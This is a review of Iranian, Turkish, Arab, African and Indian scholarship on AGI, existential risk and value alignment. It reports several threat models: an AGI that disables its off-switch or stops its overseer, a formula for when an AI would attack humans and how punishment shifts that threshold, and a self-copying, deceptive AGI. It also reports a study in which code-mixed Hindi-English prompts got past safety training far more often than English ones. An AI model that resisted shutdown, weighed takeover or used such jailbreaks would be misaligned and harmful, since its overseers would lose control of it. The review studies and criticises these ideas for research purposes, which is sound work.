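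Mahdizadeh and Banitamim (2025) introduce the same idea to Iranian readers in *Foundations of the Technological Singularity Theory*. Both are communication scholars at Allameh Tabataba'i University in Tehran, and they wrote the article in Persian for a media studies journal. They say researchers in Iran have hardly examined the theory. Much of the article summarises English-language authors such as the mathematician Vernor Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

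The most precise argument they report is the "speed explosion", which they trace to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems as capable as people take over the work of designing them. Two years later the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

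2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and an unlimited number of doublings fits into it. The calculation is correct if thinking is the only thing that takes time. Building a chip factory and testing a new design take time too, however fast the designer thinks, and physics sets limits on the chips themselves. The argument therefore supports a period of rapid acceleration, but not an infinite one. Mahdizadeh and Banitamim mention critics, including Theodore Modis, who holds that past accelerations in technology have always slowed down in the end, but they do not say who is right.

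Mahdizadeh and Banitamim call the "Omega Point" the theory's most important proposition. The French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin used the term for a final unity towards which he thought the universe was evolving. The American physicist Frank Tipler turned it into a theory of resurrection, in which future computers record everything about a person's body and mind and load it into a robot double after death. Mahdizadeh and Banitamim infer from this a future in which humans die out and robots with copied human personalities rule the Earth. They add that the Abrahamic religions, and Islam in particular, cannot accept such a theory because they teach a different resurrection and end of the world.

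Tipler's theory is a poor basis for a warning about extinction, because it concerns bringing back the dead and gives no reason why a superintelligence would get rid of the living. Mahdizadeh and Banitamim do not use the standard argument, which does give one. They still keep the extinction scenario in their conclusion, where they call AI perhaps the most dangerous technology since the atom bomb. They support this judgement largely with other people's warnings, from Stephen Hawking's in 2014 to the open letters and the first AI Safety Summit of 2023.

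Their remedies are international cooperation, policies based on shared values, and economic, political and educational priorities that put people first. All three come from a 2018 study in which the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts about people's growing dependence on AI. They are reasonable answers to that problem, but they don't include a way to keep control of a superintelligence.

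### Would AGI adopt human morality?

A stronger case for extinction risk comes from two philosophers who trained at the same university. Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi (2024), in *Investigation of the Ethical Agency of AGI*, ask what kind of moral agent an AGI would be if someone managed to build one. Their Persian article appeared in a journal of science and religion. They start from four categories that the American philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006:

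1. An ethical-impact agent is a tool whose use has good or bad effects, whether or not its maker intended them.
2. An implicit ethical agent has moral limits built into its program. Software that detects fraud, for example, may follow rules against discrimination without representing them as moral rules.
3. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from moral principles. A hospital system might give numerical weights to different values and calculate who should see which part of a patient's record.
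4. A full ethical agent makes moral decisions of many kinds and can justify them as a person would.

Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi place AGI in Moor's fourth category but think he described that category wrongly. Moor compared learning ethics to learning chess. Computers learned chess from human players, so a suitable machine might learn morality from human conduct and become an agent like a mature adult. Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi object that learning a morality is different from adopting it. They rely on the orthogonality thesis, which the Brazilian philosophers Corrêa and Oliveira also accept, and give Nick Bostrom's three arguments for it. First, David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, so correct moral beliefs would not be enough to make a machine act morally. Second, even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire could outweigh any motives the beliefs produced.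 Third, engineers might build a highly intelligent system in which nothing works like human belief or desire.

They therefore rewrite the fourth category. A full ethical agent can learn human moral principles or infer others, but nobody should assume that it will adopt ours. It can also form its own goals and principles, which may conflict with human ones. This definition improves on Moor's, but it stretches the word "ethical", because a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could now count as a full ethical agent with unusual principles.

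The article's English abstract omits its most interesting argument, a reply to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. In 2022, Müller and Cannon argued that the usual case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, requires general intelligence. The other, that any level of intelligence can serve any goal, treats intelligence as an instrument. An instrument remains under its user's control, so in their view the two premises do not combine into a valid argument. The abstract says that Müller and Cannon "demonstrated" this, but in the Persian text Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi reply that a general intelligence with goals could make and use its own tools. It would then have both kinds of intelligence, and they conclude that the argument for existential risk appears valid again.

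The reply answers the claim that a system must be either general or instrumental, but it leaves a harder objection unanswered. A system that can think about anything can also think about its own goals, and perhaps it would give up the terrible ones. Bostrom's three routes are the obvious answer, because a system that judges its goals by what it already wants has no reason to abandon them. Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi explain these routes a few pages earlier but do not apply them to this objection.

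One example from this scholarship illustrates the danger of AGI with a person, Y, who has fitted an AGI, X, with an off-switch. Being switched off would be like death for X, so X tries to disable the switch or stop Y from pressing it. The switch, which Y installed for protection, therefore gives X a reason to treat Y as a threat. Y's chance of controlling X shrinks as X becomes more capable, but Y would have no control without a switch either.

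The example is sound, but the article explains it by saying that X would feel threatened and protect itself "like a human agent", which is odd given that it criticises Moor for picturing AGI as a person. X does not need to fear death, since almost any goal would give it a reason to stay switched on. The article also infers from the orthogonality thesis that nobody can know what an AGI's goals will be. The thesis is only that many combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, which does not mean that developers have no influence over which one they get.

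### Strong AI and Islamic philosophy

Some Iranian philosophers deny that a machine could be an agent of any kind. Eslami and Geraei (2026), in *تحلیل نحوه وجود هوش مصنوعی قوی از منظر مبانی فلسفی آیت‌الله مصباح*, ask how strong AI could exist according to the principles of Mohammad-Taqi Mesbah Yazdi, an Iranian cleric and philosopher. Both are from the Imam Khomeini Educational and Research Institute in Qom. They are contributing to an established debate, since they cite Persian papers on minds and machines from 2014, 2022 and 2023. By strong AI they mean what Searle meant, and their argument runs as follows:

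1. Strong AI is the claim that a suitable computing system can truly have a mind, with consciousness, knowledge and will.
2. Only something that genuinely exists as one thing can have such states. If there is no single thing, there is nothing for the knowledge or the will to belong to.
3. Things made of parts are of two kinds. In a real compound, the parts form a new unity with a "species form", the inner principle that makes it the kind of thing it is. In a conventional compound, people treat a collection of separate things as one.
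4. Artificial objects have no species form and are therefore conventional compounds. Complexity makes no difference, and neither does the choice of hardware or software.
5. An AI system is an artificial object, so it is not one being.
6. It follows that no AI system can have knowledge, consciousness or will, because the subject that would have them is missing.

Logicians in the Islamic tradition call the last step a negation "by absence of the subject". "The present king of France is not bald" is true in this way because there is no such king. Eslami and Geraei therefore go further than claiming that computers are too simple to be conscious. In their view, a better computer would bring us no closer to strong AI, because it would only be a larger collection of parts.

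The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument depends most on the fourth, which is the one a supporter of strong AI would reject. A human body consists of cells made of molecules that were once food. Something turns these parts into a single living being, and the argument needs a reason why matter arranged by nature can acquire this unity while matter arranged by engineers never can. Synthetic biology makes the question harder. If scientists assembled a living bacterium molecule by molecule, it would be an artefact by origin and an organism in every other respect. Either it would have a species form, in which case some artefacts have one, or it would differ from an identical natural bacterium in a way nobody could ever detect.

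Even a perfect version of Eslami and Geraei's argument would have little bearing on existential risk, because the standard argument for that risk requires only that an AI system be competent. A chess program beats its opponent without wanting to win, and the WannaCry software did its damage without knowledge or will. If an AI system reliably selects actions that give it more computing power and keep it running, people may lose control of it whether it is one being or a million conventional parts. Eslami and Geraei do not claim otherwise, since they are asking whether strong AI can exist.

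Their conclusion does matter for some related questions. If a machine has no conscious self, it cannot deserve punishment or have rights, and people are to blame for any harm it causes. The conclusion would also rule out predictions in which consciousness makes a machine turn against humans, such as the Argentine philosopher Andrade's "necroware". Mahdizadeh and Banitamim come close to such a prediction when they write that AI will escape control once it becomes self-aware. They give the humanoid robot Sophia as an example of self-aware AI, though Sophia is not self-aware.

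### The singularity as an ideology

In *Kültüre Karşı Yapay Zekâ* ("Artificial Intelligence Against Culture"), published in a Turkish folklore journal, Kürkçüoğlu (2024) treats the singularity as the unnamed ideology of Silicon Valley. Kürkçüoğlu, who teaches in the communication faculty of a university in Bolu, defines the singularity as the stage at which human bodies merge with information technology. He attributes belief in it to two overlapping groups, executives such as Bill Gates, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and "gurus" such as Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark. He compares their confidence to the communist doctrine that, after a certain stage, all humanity will pass into communism of its own accord.

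The ideology rests on technological determinism, the belief that technology advances by its own logic and society has to adapt. Kürkçüoğlu thinks that if everyone in the industry expects the same future, they will design for it, stop considering alternatives, and compete more recklessly because the outcome seems settled. Furtado and Evangelista make a similar criticism in Brazil, but they believe AGI is impossible, while Kürkçüoğlu expects OpenAI or another company to build it soon. He can therefore criticise the story that companies tell about AGI and still worry about AGI itself.

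Kürkçüoğlu fears the loss of human culture. He borrows the term "Jetsons fallacy" from the historian Michael Bess for the mistake of imagining that technology will change completely while people stay the same. Bess named it after a 1960s American cartoon in which families have flying cars and robot maids but otherwise live like the viewers. Kürkçüoğlu finds the fallacy in a 2024 blog post by Altman, who assumes that people will keep their inborn desire to create and to be useful to one another, with AI to help them. As a counterexample, he notes that someone who looks things up with ChatGPT gets the answer faster but no longer learns the things they would have come across by accident. After several generations of such changes, he suggests, people may think more like machines. Businesses may also stop needing human labour, in which case people could avoid becoming obsolete only by merging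 with machines, and a large part of humanity would matter little.

This is close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment. It leads Kürkçüoğlu to think that an AI that never becomes conscious could be much more dangerous than the conscious AI usually feared in films, because it would push the world towards a single, mathematical kind of culture.

His case that the ideology exists is less convincing. He says that nearly all technology leaders agree on the singularity, but his evidence is a selection of books, blog posts and news reports. He also quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* about how good life after humanity could be and how perhaps we should hurry towards it. The passage is full of "could" and "perhaps", yet he takes it to mean that posthumanists are so fixed on their goal that they would sacrifice good things to reach it. Several of his supposed believers signed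 the 2023 letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. He reads this as proof of how serious the danger must be, but it is also evidence that they did not all think the outcome was settled.

### Human existence and the state

Al-Obaidy, who teaches political thought at the University of Baghdad, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Human Existence* (2024) in Arabic. He hypothesizes that people and AI need each other, but that AI will inevitably threaten human existence if it escapes human control. He treats AGI as a form of strong AI and includes self-awareness in its definition.

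Despite the title, much of the article is about elections. Al-Obaidy describes faked videos of politicians, chatbots that spread false claims, and automated advisers that might one day tell citizens which party serves their needs. He sometimes moves from these harms to extinction without an argument. For example, he cites the FBI's fear that China could use TikTok to influence Americans, then infers that AI can undermine governments and may even be an existential threat to humanity. This uses "existential" in a much looser sense than Bostrom's, since a government can fall without anyone dying.

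He gives better support for his hypothesis elsewhere. Developers do not fully understand how their models reach decisions and have no method that guarantees safe behaviour, so it is hard to check that a model's goals agree with human values. This is the alignment problem in outline, and it makes a loss of control possible. Whether losing control would lead to disaster depends on what the system then does and how capable it is.

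Al-Obaidy finds the intentions of the great powers that sponsor AI unclear and wants every state to strengthen its own oversight. He also calls for common international laws and a joint international authority to supervise AI, so that individual companies no longer control it. Such an authority would suit countries that use AI but do not build it. But it would depend on the consent of the powers he distrusts, and he would need to explain why they should give it.

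Work from North Africa discusses extinction more directly. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, writing in Tunis in 2025, accept the argument that AI could end humanity. An Egyptian journal has also published an article on existential risk.

### Disputes within the region

These scholars rarely respond to one another's work, even when they share a language and a subject. Their positions still conflict, most obviously over whether to fear AGI itself or whoever owns it.

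Dönmez argued in *Felsefi Bağlamda Yapay Zekâ ve 2025 Sendromu* (2020) that AI under human direction could do far more harm than AI that nobody supervises. He is a professor of Turkish-Islamic thought at Akdeniz University, and the paper appeared in the journal of a faculty of divinity. He thinks people who fear AI, who usually picture humanoid robots running out of control, should worry more about powerful people who use AI to manipulate everyone else. The "2025 syndrome" of the title is the set of problems he expected once AI had spread through business, which a chairman of Huawei had predicted would happen by 2025. Dönmez wants laws on the use of AI urgently.

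He also believes that people will never build an AI equal to themselves. He argues that people can make only what they understand, and that they do not yet understand themselves. This argument, like Vieira Pinto's view of machines, fits programs that engineers wrote line by line much better than it fits trained networks.

However, Dönmez's denial is narrower than it sounds. He distinguishes *logos*, which he uses for calculating, self-interested intelligence, from *nous*, a wisdom that includes a sound heart and sound taste. Machines may surpass people in *logos* and still lack *nous*, and he says that powerful intelligence without wisdom would certainly be destructive. His example is the machine that turns everyone into paperclips, though he credits it to Kurzweil. He therefore accepts the main point of the orthogonality thesis, but expresses it in terms from Greek philosophy.

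This weakens his ranking of the two dangers. He is right about systems that can do only what their owners ask, because those are as dangerous as their owners. But tyrants usually want living subjects, while keeping people alive would not help a system built to maximize paperclips. As systems become more capable, uncontrolled ones look like the worse danger. Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi allow for both dangers and connect them, noting that a company can escape blame for what its AI does by persuading the public that the AI is an independent agent.

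The two Turkish philosophers also disagree about whether machines would be fair. Çağatay expects science machines to have no prejudices because they have no emotions. Dönmez cites research by Aylin Çalışkan at Princeton, who found that AI systems pick up human prejudices from ordinary text, and he fears that courts will apply these prejudices more rigidly than a judge would. The evidence favours Dönmez, because a system can learn a bias from data without feeling anything.

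The dispute with the greatest practical consequences is about whether anyone can stop AGI. Ashouri Kisomi and Parvizi write that halting the progress of science is neither possible nor desirable, and ask only for great caution. Yet they argue that rules about transparency and human supervision will fail once an AGI exists, because it will have no reason to obey rules that obstruct its goals. If both claims are true, people can neither prevent AGI nor restrain it afterwards, and it is unclear what the caution they ask for could achieve. Kürkçüoğlu would regard the first claim as the determinism that makes the race more reckless. Çağatay also rejects it. He considers slowing or preventing AGI as legitimate as hastening it, provided there are good reasons, and he rules out only indifference.

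## What do scholars in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia argue, mostly in English?

Scholars in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia write much of their work on AI in English, so if English-speaking safety researchers don't cite it, language alone cannot explain why. Language still affects which African ideas reach these researchers. For example, Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, uses English-language texts from western, southern and eastern Africa and leaves out philosophy of Francophone origin.

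In much of their work, African scholars ask whose values AI should follow and never mention AGI. The Indian work ranges from a defence institute's warning about AGI to experiments on how chatbots respond to Hindi and Bengali.

### Ubuntu and personhood

Ubuntu is a Zulu term for an ethic that many philosophers regard as typical of southern Africa, and some regard as typical of all sub-Saharan Africa. Its best-known maxim is "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, everyone is born human but becomes a person, to a greater or lesser degree, through relationships with others.

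Segun describes two ways to build a moral theory on this idea. In the first, which he finds in the philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti and others, good relationships are a means to becoming fully human, so an act is right if it promotes communal relationships in a way that helps the agent develop as a person. In the second, which comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, these relationships are good in themselves. They combine identity (sharing a way of life and thinking of oneself as part of a "we") with solidarity (caring about other people's good and acting on that concern). An act is wrong if it fails to respect people's capacity for such relationships.

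Segun prefers the second theory because it can support individual rights. Kant based human dignity on reason and autonomy. In the relational theory, someone who cannot reason still has dignity, because others can care for them and include them. A baby, for example, belongs to the community because other people show it solidarity, even though it cannot yet show any itself.

Segun suggests that, on this view, a care robot could join the moral community as an object of solidarity but an autonomous weapon probably could not, and nobody would have to settle whether either is conscious. He doesn't make the robot a person's equal, because he also bases human dignity on "vital force", a liveliness that people have to a special degree. The view resembles the relational ethics that Andrade uses in Argentina, and both are limited as guides to AGI because a community can welcome a machine and still lose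 control of it.

### Whose values should AI follow?

Gwagwa, Kazim and Hilliard (2022), in *The role of the African value of Ubuntu in global AI inclusion*, argue that Ubuntu should guide how countries apply widely accepted principles of AI ethics, such as justice and autonomy. Autonomy usually means that an individual decides without undue pressure. In the relational version based on Ubuntu, the community helps a person use their abilities and choose a plan of life. A medical chatbot built on the usual idea of autonomy might speak only to the patient, while one built on the relational idea might encourage the patient to involve their family.

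Gwagwa and colleagues also want Africans to help write the principles. At a United Nations workshop in Ghana that Gwagwa attended, participants said that African countries should define their own values so they can regulate AI accordingly. The paper does not discuss AGI. Although it is about Africa, all three authors worked at universities or a company in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

They report the obvious objection that Africa is not homogeneous, so it is unclear which African values a system should follow. They add that the African Union has no effective way to make common rules. Their reply is mostly political. They blame the emphasis on Africa's differences on a "divisive agenda" and appeal to solidarity among people of African descent. This may be a good reason for African governments to negotiate together, but an engineer would still not know what a system should do when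 two communities disagree. The paper lists generosity, hospitality and compassion as parts of Ubuntu, but these don't determine whether a chatbot should side with a daughter or with her elders.

In *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*, Metz (2021) argues that utilitarianism, which requires an agent to produce the greatest total well-being, cannot account for four things that should shape a machine's behaviour: human dignity, the rights of groups, the priority of family, and self-sacrifice. For example, a machine that maximised total well-being would give a user's mother no more weight than a stranger. In the standard argument for existential risk, the danger is a machine that maximises the wrong thing, such as paperclips, but Metz objects even to one that maximises human welfare.

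Scholars of African ethics and the safety community do sometimes cite each other. Gwagwa and colleagues take their description of utilitarian AI from a 2009 paper by Carl Shulman and two co-authors. Shulman also developed the model of an AI attack that Corrêa and Oliveira borrowed. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) mentions Ubuntu and cites Metz, but only in a footnote. In the main text, Gabriel warns that building AI around a single moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on people who reject it, which Gwagwa and colleagues also fear.

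Segun is more worried about the companies that own AI. He argues that businesses adopt AI to cut costs and raise profits, and that this motive endangers community and dignity. He uses "negative added values" for harms that a system introduces, such as recommendation software that keeps people online until they become isolated. He uses "absent values" for local needs that developers ignored. In October 2020, Nigerians used Facebook to share videos and photographs of police abuse, and the company's software flagged some as false and deleted them. Facebook had designed the software to fight disinformation after the 2016 election in the United States.

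Corrêa would call the recommendation software's fault a failure of outer alignment, because time spent online is a poor measure of what is good for people. But the software may be doing exactly what the company that owns it wants, and making such software follow the company's wishes more faithfully could leave its users worse off. Anyone who proposes to align an AI system therefore has to say with whom, and Segun's answer is the people whose relationships it affects.

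Segun is less convincing when he presents the harms as a clash between African and Western values. He complains that companies treat people as mere means to profit, but Kant also objected to treating people as mere means, and a Kantian could accept most of Segun's conclusions. Some of his evidence also comes from Utah and South Wales. He leaves the question of how developers would build the values into a system to future research.

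### Can Ubuntu become a token?

Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a researcher at the University of Cape Town, thinks debates about AI often reduce Africa's contribution to a single mention of Ubuntu. In *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, a talk at Stellenbosch University, he warned that this becomes tokenism if done uncritically. He wants to use Ubuntu to challenge unequal power over AI. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) likewise finds the AI literature on Ubuntu and trust "somewhat superficial" and looks for more detail in African scholarship on other subjects.

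One test for tokenism is to remove the word "Ubuntu" from a proposal and see whether any recommendation changes. Gwagwa and colleagues do poorly. They compare Ubuntu to the golden rule, say its communitarian approach is not unique to Africa, and defend its use partly for its "practical and symbolic benefit". Metz does better, because a machine that put family first would behave differently from one that maximised welfare. To pass, Nyamnjoh's own proposal would need to specify who should gain power over AI and how.

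Other scholars doubt that developers can build Ubuntu into a machine at all. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, argues that chatbots simulate relationships without sharing in human life, and do not offer the mutual recognition and shared vulnerability that Ubuntu depends on. Naidoo fears that people will get used to one-sided relationships and that South Africa will develop a "relational apartheid", in which poorer people increasingly deal with machines while others deal with human beings. Naidoo thinks designers can build systems that support communities, but that a machine cannot itself have Ubuntu.

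This is compatible with Segun's suggestion about care robots, because one can receive solidarity without being able to return it. It also separates two goals that the phrase "aligning AI with Ubuntu" combines. A system might reliably avoid damaging people's relationships without being capable of having one. That would be enough for safety, but not for someone who needs comfort from another person.

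### African work on AGI and superintelligence

Some African institutions do discuss AGI. The Global Center on AI Governance, in *Development knowledge politics and imagining the future of AI in Africa*, observes that the story of a single path to AGI has dominated discussion of AI's future for several years. Segun, who works at the same centre, was later the first author of *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which includes existential risks in its definition of AI safety and separates immediate risks from remote, potentially catastrophic ones. One of his co-authors, Cecil Abungu, has also argued that countries in the global South need to care about highly capable AI.

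Edmund Terem Ugar, of the University of Johannesburg, takes the opposite view in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse* (2025). He calls superintelligence futuristic hype that distracts ethicists from bias and discrimination in existing systems. He argues that such machines are not feasible in the near future, and that ethicists should stop picturing them as human-like agents with goals.

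Evidence about what researchers do can test the charge of distraction. Most of the AI ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied never refer to AI safety, so their authors don't seem to have been distracted. Ugar's forecast also looks weaker than it did in 2025, because AI has become much more capable since then. Even if he were right about the date, a few ethicists could prepare for a distant danger while most worked on bias.

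A chapter from Stellenbosch University asks whether superintelligence would be worth having. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* is for a book called *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, and the university's website hosts a draft from before peer review, so the final version may differ. The chapter responds to enthusiasts who would accept more climate damage now in the hope that superintelligence will repair it later. It argues against them in four steps:

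1. Intelligence is not a single scale. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have the abilities that suit their own lives, and extra abilities can cost more energy than they are worth.
2. A system with every possible ability might solve any solvable problem. But nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change came too late.
3. A useful system would therefore have to be more limited and work on human problems at human speed. Its limits might deprive it of the very abilities that those problems require.
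4. Problems such as poverty and climate change persist partly because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A clever plan does not make them do so.

The fourth step is a good reply to the promise that superintelligence will fix the climate, since governments already know many ways to cut emissions. The case against superintelligence arriving soon has held up less well, because it relies on studies of AI's weaknesses from 2024 and earlier.

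A superintelligence could be dangerous even if its benefits are doubtful. If intelligence has many dimensions, a system could be far better than people at breaking into computers and no better at making peace. It might be useless against climate change and still very hard to stop. The chapter accepts a version of this worry. It argues that a limited superintelligence would probably understand human goals, which makes accidental extinction less likely, but would need enough autonomy to choose its own goals, some of which might be bad for people.

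Societies control people with rewards and punishments, and the chapter suggests that something similar may be necessary for superintelligence. Shulman's formula shows how much punishment could help. In the earlier example, success was worth 100 to the system, cooperation 60 and failure 0, so it attacked once its chance of winning passed 60 per cent. If a punishment lowers the value of failure to −100, the threshold rises to (60 + 100) ÷ (100 + 100), or 80 per cent. Punishment therefore deters a system that might lose but has little effect on one that is almost sure to win. Human societies rarely face this problem, because no individual can defeat everyone else.

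Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, object that descriptions of the worst AI catastrophe, whether a paperclip maximiser, a rogue AGI or control of information by a few companies, depend on a culture's idea of intelligence. An account of intelligence based on Ubuntu would differ greatly from one common among American developers. Gwagwa and Mollema consider it more realistic to fear that rich countries and their companies will write the rules, and that other societies will lose the concepts they use to understand their own lives.

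They are right that culture affects which futures people find attractive. Their example is an AGI companion that helps each user pursue personal life goals, which assumes a view of how people should live. But followers of Ubuntu and Californian engineers may define intelligence differently, and a machine that killed everyone would still end both communities, so cultural differences matter far more for the outcomes in which people survive.

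Other scholars approach AGI through theology or the work of Ray Kurzweil. Ullrich (2023), in *The Singularity of AI?*, published in the *Stellenbosch Theological Journal*, returns to Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of computer intelligence, which Corrêa and Oliveira also used. Okoli and Umeogu (2025), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Technological Singularity in Nigerian-African Society*, examine what Kurzweil's singularity would mean for Nigeria and Africa. Kassa (2025), who works at Villanova University in the United States, draws on African philosophy in *Ancient Wisdom, African Philosophy, and Future Technology* to argue against pausing technological development over existential risk. He says such pauses could hold back human flourishing.

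### AGI as the Brahmastra

In 2026, India's Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA) published a brief that warns directly about AGI. *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra* compares AGI to the most powerful weapon in the Hindu epics. It gives its author's views, not those of the institute or the Indian government.

In the *Mahabharata*, only a few warriors know how to use the Brahmastra, and a teacher passes the knowledge to a student he considers worthy. The teacher Drona chooses badly when he instructs his son, Ashwatthama. Near the end of the war, Ashwatthama fires the weapon in anger, and the hero Arjuna fires his own in reply. Arjuna sees what will happen and recalls his weapon, but Ashwatthama does not know how to recall his. It strikes an unborn child, and only divine intervention undoes the harm.

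According to the brief, the danger is that AGI will improve, protect and copy itself, and perhaps deceive people. The brief concludes that power should go only to those mature enough to follow *dharma*, or right conduct, and that AGI should not arrive until someone takes responsibility for the consequences.

Some of the comparison fits well. Drona carelessly gave the weapon to a son he trusted too much, and a company or government could likewise give the wrong people access to a powerful system. The rules of war also failed when they mattered, because both sides wanted to win. Arjuna's reply resembles an arms race, in which even a careful party uses a dangerous technology because a reckless one has done so.

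However, the story leaves out the hardest part of controlling AGI, which is that nobody may know how to do it. The Brahmastra has no aims of its own, and Arjuna knows how to command it. The danger comes from Ashwatthama, who lacks that skill. According to the brief itself, AGI may stop being a tool under human control, and in that case giving it to Arjuna would be little safer than giving it to Ashwatthama. Choosing a worthy holder helps against misuse, but preventing a loss of control also requires a reliable method of alignment.

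The Brahmastra also spreads differently from AGI. A warrior has to learn it from someone who knows it, so a careful teacher can stop it from spreading. Several companies can develop AGI independently, and a thief can copy the finished software. No one has a teacher's authority to choose who holds AGI, and the companies building it decided for themselves to do so.

The brief proposes an international organisation like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), through which governments fight money laundering and terrorist financing. The FATF sets guidelines and sends evaluators to check how well countries follow them. The brief also suggests regional bodies, and recommends that India take the lead because it represents the global South and stands outside the rivalry between the great powers.

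Inspections and common standards would be useful, and a country outside the rivalry might be a more acceptable organiser than the United States or China. A government can correct weak banking rules after a bad evaluation, but an evaluation would come too late if an AGI had already escaped control. The new body would therefore have to examine systems before companies finish or release them. It would also need the countries with the most advanced laboratories to join, and the brief doesn't explain why they would.

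The brief also says that in an ideal world AI would be democratised, with its benefits available to all, but this is hard to reconcile with the story, which supports keeping the greatest power in very few hands. Governments could share the benefits while restricting access to the systems, as they do with nuclear electricity. They would then have to decide who runs the systems, and Drona got that kind of decision wrong.

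### Hindu philosophy and alignment

*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2024) also uses Drona, but to argue for sharing a dangerous power, whereas the IDSA brief argues for restricting one. Kush Varshney, who works at IBM Research in New York State, retells the story of Ekalavya, a boy from a tribal community whom Drona refuses to teach archery. Ekalavya teaches himself in front of a statue of Drona and becomes the world's best archer. Drona then demands his right thumb as a fee, and Ekalavya can no longer use what he has learned. Varshney reads the story as showing how powerful people keep knowledge from others by demanding too much in return.

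Varshney argues that companies repeat a colonial habit when they align language models. They offer closed models that users cannot properly change, treat one set of values as universal, and express those values as written instructions. He contrasts this with Hindu traditions, which also teach morality through stories, painting and dance. His main concept is *vishesha-dharma*, the conduct that is right for a particular person in a particular situation. It qualifies the common duties, or *sadharana-dharma*, such as not harming others and telling the truth. For example, a soldier may kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor may lie to protect a patient from shock.

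He sets four requirements for alignment. Developers who build on a model must be able to adjust it, the values must come from the communities that will use it, those values need not be commands, and the process must be affordable. He recommends low-rank adaptation, a technique that adds a relatively small set of trainable numbers to a model instead of changing all its existing ones. Each community could then have its own version without paying to train a model from scratch.

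The proposal allows for disagreement between communities better than a search for one set of African values does. Disagreement within a community remains a problem, because each community's version of a model will reflect the views of whoever adjusts it. This matters especially for *vishesha-dharma*, which depends partly on a person's station in life. Varshney discusses critics who point to caste and patriarchy in Hindu society, and he replies by citing a writer who holds that Hinduism can do without both. But a developer could still train a model on the older view that accepts them and call it the community's values. Users can also abuse exceptions by falsely claiming to be the soldier or the doctor.

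The greatest difficulty is safety. Varshney notes that further training can undo a model's alignment, and he wants developers to be free to do this. He answers those who think this too dangerous by citing an argument that open models add only negligible risk, but that argument concerned the models of 2023 and 2024, and it gets weaker as models become more capable. He also calls the objection paternalistic, which does not show that it is false. If an open model could help someone build a weapon, one developer's decision to remove its limits would endanger communities that had no part in that decision.

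His distinction between common and particular duties suggests a compromise he does not propose. Communities could set the particular duties, while the rules against mass killing and resisting human control would apply to every version. This would require some central authority over the models, and he wants to reduce that authority.

Relational traditions also disagree with one another. Metz wants machines to respect the priority of family, but Varshney reports a Hindu ideal under which specially favouring one's own children is selfish. An AI assistant helping an official choose between a nephew and a better-qualified stranger would therefore find conflicting guidance in these two non-Western philosophies. Varshney also complains that proposals for relational AI ethics, including those based on Ubuntu, have not yet challenged the assumption that one morality suits everyone.

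Chinmay Pandya, pro vice chancellor of Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya, a university in northern India, worries more about what people will have left to do than about which values AI follows. In *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (2024), he says that people are slowly becoming irrelevant as algorithms take over decisions. He connects free will with responsibility for one's actions and with spiritual growth, so a system that takes away human agency threatens both *dharma* and *moksha*, or liberation from the cycle of birth and death.

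This comes close to gradual disempowerment, and it adds a reason to fear disempowerment even if AI treats people well. Suppose an AI system made every important decision for a woman and always chose what she would have wanted. This would be a success under many theories of alignment. On Pandya's view, she would still have lost something essential, because nobody else can do her moral and spiritual work. The idea needs a limit, since people already leave many decisions to doctors and pilots without losing their purpose. His remedies include ethical frameworks, education and cooperation between disciplines, but he does not use them to specify which decisions people should keep.

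The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation with staff in the United States and Europe, published the essay on its website as part of its work on traditional religions. So the safety community does publish some Indian thought when it looks for it.

### Alignment in South Asian languages

Indian computer scientists study a more immediate problem, which is that safety training in English often fails in other languages. In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) bring together four studies they carried out with colleagues. Banerjee and Mukherjee are at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. Unlike the Rhode Island and Warsaw teams that reviewed multilingual safety, they work in a region whose languages they test.

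One study examined code-mixing, the everyday habit of combining languages such as Hindi and English in one sentence. Harmful requests succeeded about 9 per cent of the time in English and about 69 per cent of the time when rephrased in mixed language. In some Arabic and Hindi cases the rate passed 90 per cent. The researchers found that mixing languages drew the model's attention away from words such as "violence" and towards harmless parts of the sentence. A correction that restored attention to the dangerous words recovered about 80 per cent of the lost safety.

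Another study used 3,150 harmful or borderline requests in ten languages, including Bengali. The team looked for the parts of each model most responsible for harmful answers in each language and adjusted only those. Changing about 3 per cent of a model's internal numbers made it safer in all ten languages without reducing its general ability. A third study corrected facts in English and found that the corrections often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

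The remaining study, by Banerjee and colleagues, shows why translation is not enough. Models that looked safe on standard tests for toxic language still gave answers that local annotators considered insulting or harmful to their cultures. Training on the annotators' preferences made such answers much less common. They therefore want communities to help define harm as well as report it. This is a practical version of what Gwagwa and colleagues and Varshney ask for, though it too depends on who in a community becomes an annotator.

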